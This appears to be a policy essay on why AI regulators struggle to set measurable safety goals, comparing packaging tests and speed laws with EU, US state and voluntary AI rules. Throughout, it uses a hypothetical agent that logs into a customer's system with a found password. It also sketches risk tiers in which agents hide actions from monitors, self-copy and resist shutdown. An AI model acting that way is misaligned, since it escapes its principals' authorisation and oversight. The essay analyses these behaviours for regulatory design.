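# Setting measurable AI safety goals when regulators cannot say what they want from developers

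## What would a measurable safety goal for AI look like?

A safety goal specifies the outcome a regulator wants, such as how rare a given harm should be. Some industries have exact ones. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that figure with practice in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt.

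Governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists duties that the European Union's AI Act places on these companies, including evaluating their models, assessing and mitigating "systemic" risks, and reporting serious incidents. A company can carry out all of these duties without anyone having decided how much risk may remain. Regulators of other products have faced the same problem, and a bottle of aspirin is a simpler example of it than an AI model.

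### The chain from purpose to test

In 1970 the US Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act to protect small children from medicines and household chemicals. The Act's rules, listed under *Poison Prevention Packaging* in the Code of Federal Regulations, connect that purpose to a laboratory result in several steps.

The safety goal is a package that is "significantly difficult for children under 5 years of age to open" but not difficult for a normal adult to use. The goal leads to a requirement, which is a duty that an inspector can check a firm has met. With some exceptions, companies that sell aspirin, turpentine or certain furniture polishes must put them in such a package. "Significantly difficult" is still too vague to inspect, so the regulator needs a metric, which is a quantity to measure. Here the metric is the share of tested children who fail to open the package.

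A measurable goal also needs a pass mark. According to *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the agency in charge, at least 85% of children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes and at least 80% must fail over the full ten, while at least 90% of adults must succeed. The last part of the goal is the test that produces these numbers. Testers give the package to panels of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. Partway through, they show the children how to open it, and the 80% mark applies after that demonstration (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015).

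The adult half of the test stops a manufacturer from passing with a bottle that nobody can open. The definition also does not require perfection, since a package can qualify even if some children get into it.

One objective for AI could be that *an AI agent must stay within what it was authorised to do*. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, and left to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose a company tells an agent to chase unpaid invoices and gives it access to the accounts. In an old email, the agent finds a password to a customer's own system. Logging in would settle a query about an invoice faster, but nobody has authorised it. Most people would agree that the objective forbids this, but agreement is harder to find further down the chain.

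| Link | Child-resistant packaging | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect small children from poisoning by household products | Protect people and organisations from agents that act without permission |
| Safety goal | Packages that young children find significantly difficult to open and adults do not | Agents seldom step outside their authorisation, and almost never in ways that do serious harm |
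| Requirement | Sellers of listed products must use packages that pass | A developer must not release an agent that oversteps more often than a set rate |
| Metric | Share of children who fail to open the package; share of adults who succeed | Share of tasks in which the agent takes at least one unauthorised action |
| Pass mark | 85% and 80% of children; 90% of adults | No more than X tasks in Y |
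| Test | Panels of children and adults with real packages, against the clock | Trial tasks with known limits, and some way to spot each overstep |

The agent column is incomplete. X and Y are blank, and "seldom" is as vague as "significantly difficult". It is unclear whether permission must come from the employee who typed the instruction, the employer, or the customer whose system the agent entered, and whether a blocked attempt counts as an overstep. There is also no counterpart yet to the adult panel. An agent that asked permission before every step would score perfectly but be close to useless, so a regulator would probably want a second metric for work done. Even a complete set of entries could fail on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

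### What happens when a link is missing

Any of these links can be missing even when the others are sound. Montana's daytime speed law, for example, set no numerical limit and required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions". One morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for about eight miles on a dry road with little traffic, clocked it at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. Stanko appealed, and the Montana Supreme Court decided the case in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998).

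The state had not set a speed that separated legal from illegal driving, though nobody in the case disputed the purpose of the law or the reading of 85. The officer thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. The judges asked the state's attorney general how fast a driver in a sound car, on a clear day and a dry road, could go and be sure of staying legal. He replied that it depended and that he could not give them a number. The statute listed factors for drivers and police to consider, including traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead, but did not weight or rank them. About 190 officers on the road each applied the list using their own judgement.

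The court struck down the speed provision as unconstitutionally vague, by four votes to three according to the news report *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. The attorney general then planned to ask the legislature for fixed limits. The judges applied a doctrine about criminal statutes, so the ruling does not show that a vague civil duty on an AI company would also be struck down. But such a duty would create the same practical problem, because a developer required to keep its agents within "reasonable" bounds could measure oversteps carefully and still not know whether it was complying.

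AI regulation often has a metric and a pass mark but no definition of how much harm is too much. The EU's AI Act, for example, identifies models that may carry systemic risk by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computation is easy to measure, so developers can work out whether a model crosses the threshold. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, computation is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Regulators therefore use it only as a first filter, to decide which models need a closer look.

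Capability thresholds have a milder form of the same gap. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when developers tie them to what a model can do rather than to a concrete accident. A risk threshold instead sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Regulators may also lack a way to test whether a goal has been met. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop of US regulators and researchers, several of whom distinguished harms that officials can observe from harms they can only predict. An instrument in a smokestack measures emissions continuously, but a regulator has to rely on a model to estimate the rate of meltdowns at a nuclear plant that has never had one. Testers can count an AI agent's small oversteps by running a thousand trial tasks, but they would probably have to predict the rate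 of rare oversteps that do grave damage, as regulators do with meltdowns.

### What is wanted, how much is enough, and how anyone would know

Much of the confusion about AI safety targets comes from treating three questions as one: what outcome we want, how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it. Montana's speed law had an answer to the first (safe roads) and a partial answer to the third (an officer with a speedometer), but it failed on the second because it did not define how fast was too fast. Standard risk management separates these questions more clearly. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation first sets objectives, for example that no single failure shall cause loss of life, and then sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

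People easily confuse the questions of which outcome is wanted, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. A developer who announces that its agent overstepped in 2% of trial tasks has reported a measurement, but whether 2% is good enough is a separate judgement. A regulator who declares that agents must respect their authorisation has named an outcome without saying how to measure it or what result would be good enough.

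A regulator can decide how much safety is enough without deciding how much harm is tolerable. Coglianese and colleagues note that standards can rest on an appropriate level of risk or on what known technology can achieve. The packaging rules lean towards feasibility. Before the CPSC sets a standard, it must find that the hazard to children calls for special packaging and that such packaging is "technically feasible, practicable, and appropriate" for the product. It does not have to name an acceptable number of poisoned children. A regulator can therefore set a pass mark of 85% without a risk threshold, which is encouraging for anyone who has to write AI rules before society has agreed on one. However, a feasible pass mark does not ensure that the remaining harm is small.

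### Four ways to write the rule

Once a regulator has some idea of what it wants, it still has to choose the form of the command.

A prescriptive rule specifies an action to take or avoid. For example, a speed limit forbids driving faster than 70 miles per hour on the motorway. A prescriptive rule for AI agents might require them to get a person's approval before making any payment.

Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. The packaging rules are one example, and they forbid the CPSC to prescribe specific packaging designs. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives another example, a duty to show that everyone can get out of a building within a set time. The "X tasks in Y" row of the table shows the version for AI agents.

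Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for, assess and control its own risks. A food manufacturer, for instance, may have to identify where contamination could enter its process, write down how it will prevent that, and follow the plan. An AI developer under such a rule would have to identify the ways its agents might exceed their authorisation and document its controls, but the rule would not set a permitted rate of oversteps.

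Principles-based regulation sets a broad duty and leaves the details for later. Schuett and colleagues give the example of "drive at a reasonable speed" and, for AI, the principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Another AI principle would be "take reasonable care that agents stay within their authorisation".

People use these labels inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues note that other writers have called principles-based regulation "performance-based", and the National Academies say that some professionals use "performance-based" for management-based rules. Management-based rules are also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they dictate how a firm must run part of its business. A rule that contains a number is not necessarily performance-based, because it may regulate conduct, as the motorway speed limit does.

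Precision varies within each type too. A regulator could require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the rails. Coglianese and colleagues class the first as a loose performance standard and the second as a tight one. It is better to think of standards as a range from loose to tight, and a regulator can set rules at more than one point on it. According to the legal guide *Montana’s Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*, Montana now has a daytime limit of 70 miles per hour on ordinary roads and also requires people to drive in a "careful and prudent manner" whatever the limit.

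### What makes a target usable

A target is usable if the developer can act on it, an inspector can check it, and meeting it makes the harm less likely. Montana's old speed law failed the first two conditions because a driver could not tell how far to slow down, and two officers could judge the same car differently. Coglianese and colleagues say that a regulator using performance standards must be able to specify, measure and monitor performance.

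The third condition is harder to establish, as the packaging rules show. The CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities* reports that deaths of children under five from the products the rules cover fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016 to 2018. Much else changed over those decades, so we can't credit the packaging with the whole drop. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) gives a narrower estimate from a CPSC researcher, who credited the packaging with a 45% fall in annual child deaths from swallowing prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. The agency was assessing its own rule, but it did measure deaths rather than test scores.

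A product can pass a safety test without achieving the safety goal. A medicine bottle that passes every test does not protect a child if an adult leaves the cap loose. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported on a set of cases in which children had swallowed medicines. In 18% of them, someone had not closed the cap properly, and in 25%, the medicine was kept in another container. The CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced the adult test panel, then aged 18 to 45, with people aged 50 to 70. The EPA, the environmental regulator, agreed that more people would buy packages and use them properly if they were easier to use. This change brought the test closer to the original safety goal, more than twenty years after the first rules.

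These conditions also conflict with each other. A target can be close to the ultimate objective or many causal steps before it. In aviation, Coglianese and colleagues compare a duty to prevent injuries from crashes with a duty to give an aircraft enough engine power to climb quickly. The broad duty addresses the harm directly but gives engineers little guidance. The engine rule is easy to follow and check, but its value depends on how much slow climbing contributes to crashes.

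The same choice arises for AI agents. A regulator could require developers to log everything an agent does. Developers could comply quickly and an inspector could confirm it in an afternoon, but an agent can exceed its authorisation while the log is running. A ban on serious harm from unauthorised actions would target the problem directly, but an inspector could find a breach only after the damage. A goal based on the share of trial tasks in which the agent exceeds its authorisation falls between these two. Developers can work to reduce that share and inspectors can rerun the trials, but neither can tell from the score alone whether the agent will behave the same way in a real company's accounts.

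## What do AI laws now ask of developers, and where do they stop short of a goal?

By December 2026, five main instruments applied to frontier developers or were about to: the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. All five name some kind of harm, and the state laws also specify its size, but none limits how likely the harm may be. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, at least initially.

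### Europe requires a pass mark but leaves it blank

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, the two parts of a risk threshold, but its definition of "systemic risk" gives a number for neither. That definition covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model.

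A Code of Practice details how companies should assess and mitigate such risk. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that a company can use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties, but the Code does not replace them.

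The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must set measurable risk tiers that refer at least to the model's capabilities and include one the model has not reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justify that method, and add a safety margin for what it does not know. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

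A company might set tiers for loss of control. An agent would be in the lowest tier if it can use a stray password, in the middle tier if it can also hide this from the people monitoring it, and in the top tier if it can copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. The company might release a middle-tier agent as long as a second system watches it, while a competitor might refuse to release anything above the lowest tier. Both could satisfy the Code if they justified their choices well enough.

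This comes closer than anything in US law to fully connecting a law's purpose to a test, because a company must at least have a metric and a pass mark. The Commission can also dispute them. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. An official who thinks a company's pass mark is too lax therefore has a way to challenge it, but no official figure to compare it with.

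Enforcement has only just started. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, though Arab48 notes that a request does not imply a breach. By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

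Some official guidance has followed, but so far it is easier to find on organisation than on risk levels. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code about who inside a company answers for risk. It separates four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and includes a detailed checklist. An inspector could use the checklist to find out whether somebody holds each responsibility, but not how much risk that person may accept.

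The EU had a similar problem with a much more familiar harm, so the trouble is not just that these harms are exotic. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Anyone can recognise the forbidden output, but a general-purpose image tool breaks the rule only if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) describe adequate safeguards as ones that prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but they give no acceptable rate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid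 gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, does contain numbers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

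- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The figures set how severe an event must be to fall under SB 53, but they don't limit how likely such an event may be. Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its model will contribute to such an event in the next year, and another estimates 1 in 1,000,000. The first estimate is ten thousand times higher, but SB 53 has no numerical threshold that would treat the two differently. Only the words "foreseeable" and "material" bear on likelihood, and SB 53 defines neither. A court might or might not decide that a one-in-a-million chance is too remote to be material.

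A court ruling on what "material" means would still not give developers a safety goal. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to define what a developer's documents must cover, but it does not forbid developers to create such a risk. If a court held that "material" meant any risk above 1 in 10,000, a large developer whose model exceeded that threshold would have to assess the risk, describe its safeguards and publish a summary. It could then release the model if its own policy allowed it.

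An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at harm to more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the number had fallen to 50 by the Assembly's later analysis. Halving it widened the range of events that developers have to write about, without changing how much risk they may run. The single-incident rule narrows that range. An agent that broke into a thousand customers' systems in unrelated cases, doing $2 million of damage each time, would cause $2 billion of losses without any one incident reaching the damage threshold.

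The main duty falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must include the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so the developer picks the thresholds. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish the required documents, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

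California would probably never learn about the agent from the invoice example. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore record thousands of small oversteps without having to report any of them to the state.

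SB 53 is a disclosure law, and its drafters did not claim to be writing a safety standard. Its stated intent was "to create more transparency", though the legislature also found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The numbers in the law help define what developers must disclose.

### New York drops a broad duty, and Illinois adds an auditor

New York came closer to setting a safety goal but later retreated from it. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s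 SB 53* notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which is a loose test of likelihood.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, because the bill banned "unreasonable" risk without defining it. The legislature could have added a definition, but the amendment she signed in March 2026 instead dropped the ban and adopted California's approach. The two states now require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

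The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and recommend changes to it. That office might one day propose a risk limit, but the extra requirements the Act explicitly allows for concern reporting and publication.

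Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law uses the "same core regulatory template". But Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

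The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be independent of the developer. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

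The audit under SB 315 tests developers against their own protocols. Suppose a developer's framework promises to run each new agent through 1,000 trial tasks and to hold back any agent that oversteps its authorisation in more than 5% of them. An auditor could usefully discover that the developer ran only 600 tasks, or released an agent that had overstepped in 7%. But SB 315 gives the auditor no standard for judging 5% too high, and the framework need not include a percentage at all. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 loosely to securities law and observes that it does not empower Illinois to say which models are good or bad.

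### A voluntary promise about access

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to the objective that an agent must stay within its authorisation. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will have controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

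Read literally, this allows no oversteps. But it is unclear whose intentions count, just as it was unclear whose permission the invoice agent needed, and the company that built the agent may never have considered the situation. Without a test, zero oversteps is also only an aspiration. A developer that found ten oversteps in ten thousand tasks could not tell from the Accord whether it had broken its promise or was doing rather well.

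The Accord also commits each company to having an internal team that checks its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which again means as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary, and Trump described what he was seeing as "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

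| Instrument | Harm it names | Number | Who sets acceptable risk | What an enforcer or auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk to health, safety, security, rights or society | None for severity or likelihood | The company, though the Commission can dispute it | Risk assessments, the case for each tier, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or loss of control | More than 50 people or $1 billion; no likelihood | The developer | Published documents, incident reports, compliance with the developer's own framework |
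| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The developer | As in California, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | As in California | As in California | The developer | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to systems | None | The company | No state enforcer; an outside evaluator checks that controls work as intended |

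Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes other planned changes, including wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. These changes would tell the government more about what developers are doing, but none would set a limit on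 risk.

### What the developers wrote in the blank

The limits that matter in practice are therefore in documents the companies wrote themselves. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all predate any legal requirement in these laws to have such a document.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly work through capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels". The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's SB 53 starts at 51 people, a much lower threshold. The company and the legislature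 each chose their threshold when nobody had given them a figure, but SB 53 now requires OpenAI to manage the smaller catastrophes too.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out Critical, its top level, for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would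 get the full capabilities.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions after the model crossed the highest threshold, Critical. That may well have been a sound decision, but OpenAI had defined the threshold, judged that Astra met it, and decided which controls were good enough for release. An official who disagreed about the controls could have asked for more evidence, and in Europe could have gone further, but would have had no agreed level of risk to cite.

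Anthropic had to make a judgement in the other direction, and concluded that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Yet its June 2026 system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks, stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible, because helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon, but the conclusion depends heavily on where the company draws that distinction.

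A developer can also move the threshold, or change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one carries on, but a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own model less dangerous. An aircraft maker cannot accept a higher failure rate just because another manufacturer is about to launch a similar plane. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change of this kind to publish it with a justification within 30 days, but does not require anyone's consent.

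### Who should set the pass mark?

There is a decent case for leaving safety goals to developers. They know the most about their models, can test them long before release, and see failures that no outsider would think to look for. Governments start with much less information. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need developers to disclose capabilities and safety practices before they can track the risks and respond to them. On this view, disclosure laws let regulators learn enough to set a goal later.

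A law that leaves the details to developers should also last longer. Tests written for the chatbots of a few years ago would have been of little use for agents that find passwords and use them. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia made a related point when he objected to a proposed three-year limit on state AI rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted by Keith). A legally binding framework is also better than a voluntary one, because a large developer that quietly ignores its own policy can now face a penalty in California, while in 2024 it risked embarrassment.

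The objection is that developers set their own pass mark, so the laws can penalise the wrong company. If one developer promises that its agents will overstep in no more than 1% of trial tasks and they overstep in 2%, it has broken the law. A second developer that promises 10% and achieves 9% has complied, even though the first developer's agents are much safer. Both companies then have a reason to promise less next time, or to avoid percentages altogether.

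I don't expect SB 53's fines alone to drive this, because they are small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law's framework duty covers. The EU can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can also challenge the reasoning behind a weak promise, so the objection applies less to its version of the design.

Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them design tests and choose safeguards, but a poor one for letting them decide how large a chance of 50 deaths the public should bear. That question isn't technical, and most of the people at risk are not their customers or staff.

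Legislatures have already written into law the numbers most likely to go out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. That review does not have to include the definition of catastrophic risk. A limit on likelihood would probably stay current longer than a limit on computing power, since aviation's figure of one in a billion does not depend on the type of engine. But nobody can yet test a frontier model against such a limit, which seems to me a much better defence of the present laws than the worry that numbers go out of date.

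## Why can regulators not say what they want?

An official who has to fill in the pass mark for AI agents, "no more than X tasks in Y", might leave it blank for any of four reasons. She may not know enough, because nobody has shown her how an agent's record in trials relates to what it does in a real company's accounts. The public and its representatives may disagree about how much overstepping to accept in exchange for useful agents. Her objectives may conflict, for instance if the law requires both a record of everything an agent reads and strict privacy for the people whose email it reads. Finally, vagueness may suit the people who wrote the law.

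All four causes can produce the same kind of statute, with "reasonable" or "adequate" where a number might have gone, but they need different remedies. Research can fill a gap in knowledge, but somebody with the authority to decide has to settle a disagreement about values. A regulator with conflicting objectives has to rank them or give one up. If vagueness suits the people who wrote the statute, more research and consultation may only give them reasons to wait, so the remedy is to make vagueness work against their interests. A rough way to tell the causes apart is to imagine that the regulator had a perfect measuring instrument. If the official could then write down what she wants from developers, she had only lacked knowledge.

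### The argument from crash tests

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that the missing knowledge is a causal theory. Approving a product before release makes sense only if test results are evidence of later performance. We can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because physics explains which factors matter, such as speed, acceleration and the car's construction.

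Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, has no comparable theory. Training adjusts billions of internal values until the model reproduces patterns in its data, and nobody can say in general which features of a request will change the answer. A good score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, therefore does not guarantee that the model will do well on other questions.

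The researchers showed how fragile such scores are using 160 dangerous test cases from a safety benchmark, including requests for help with smuggling cocaine. They wrote each case in 20 ways, keeping the harmful content but changing details such as capital letters and the wording of the surrounding instructions. Eleven models answered every version, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across the versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. A model close to the pass mark could therefore pass or fail because of small changes in how the test was written.

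All eleven were fairly small models that anyone can download, so phrasing may not change the scores of 2026's frontier models by the same amount. The experiment also doesn't fully support the argument. Scores that vary with phrasing are imprecise, but a tester can partly deal with that by trying many phrasings and reporting the worst result.

Drugs and cars also fail after passing their tests, but Stanovsky and colleagues argue for holding AI to a higher standard because deep learning has no theory to correct after a failure. When a drug or car fails, they say, scientists correct the theory, and regulators then correct the rules. Their example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants and led US regulators to demand stricter trials.

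They propose that regulators stop relying on benchmarks and sort uses of AI into two tiers. In high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the system however well it scored. In low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, a warning label would be enough. But they leave regulators to decide which risks are acceptable, so regulators who adopted the scheme would still have to say what they want.

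### Can statistics replace a theory?

A test can be useful without a causal theory behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, with good reason to think it relieved pain, before pharmacologists worked out how in 1971. Sampling can provide similar evidence about AI. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 trial tasks without an overstep, and those tasks are a random sample of the ones it will meet at work. An inspector can then be 95% confident that its true overstep rate is below about 1 in 1,000, without knowing why the agent behaves well.

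Rarer failures are harder to count because test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to extrapolate from small test sets. They estimated the probability *p* that each query would produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then looked at the ten queries with the highest *p*. When they converted *p* to the score −log(−log *p*), the highest score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they could extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more queries.

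When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the true risk could still be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. In a broader set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

These forecasts need the test queries to resemble the real ones, an assumption that Jones and colleagues state. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its test and "deployment" queries came from a random split of one pool of 7,725. An invoice agent that passed its trials on customer accounts might later get access to a payroll system, and those trials could not be used to estimate its risk there. Researchers could predict trouble in untested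 systems if they had a causal theory of when agents overstep. For example, the theory might be that agents do so when a deadline is close and a password is available.

Gadi Perl, who co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, has since proposed a statistical alternative in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which a system must work. A tester would then sample the system's behaviour across those conditions and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, without needing to see inside the model. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or a noisy sensor, but they did not certify a real one.

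This method has an explicit boundary instead of a theory. The certificate does not cover conditions outside the stated range or deliberate attacks. Its formal guarantee also holds only if the model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but they often don't when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. Engineers can list most of the relevant conditions for a braking system, but listing everything that an agent might find in a company's email would be much harder.

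Monitoring after release can catch some of the problems that tests missed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want clinics to run separate statistical tests for whether the incoming data have changed and whether the system's performance has fallen. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends permitting only the use that the evidence supports, and then monitoring it. For example, evidence that a model drafts good messages for a clinician to review does not show that it can safely advise patients alone. By the same reasoning, a regulator could let an agent draft payment reminders long before letting it log in to any account.

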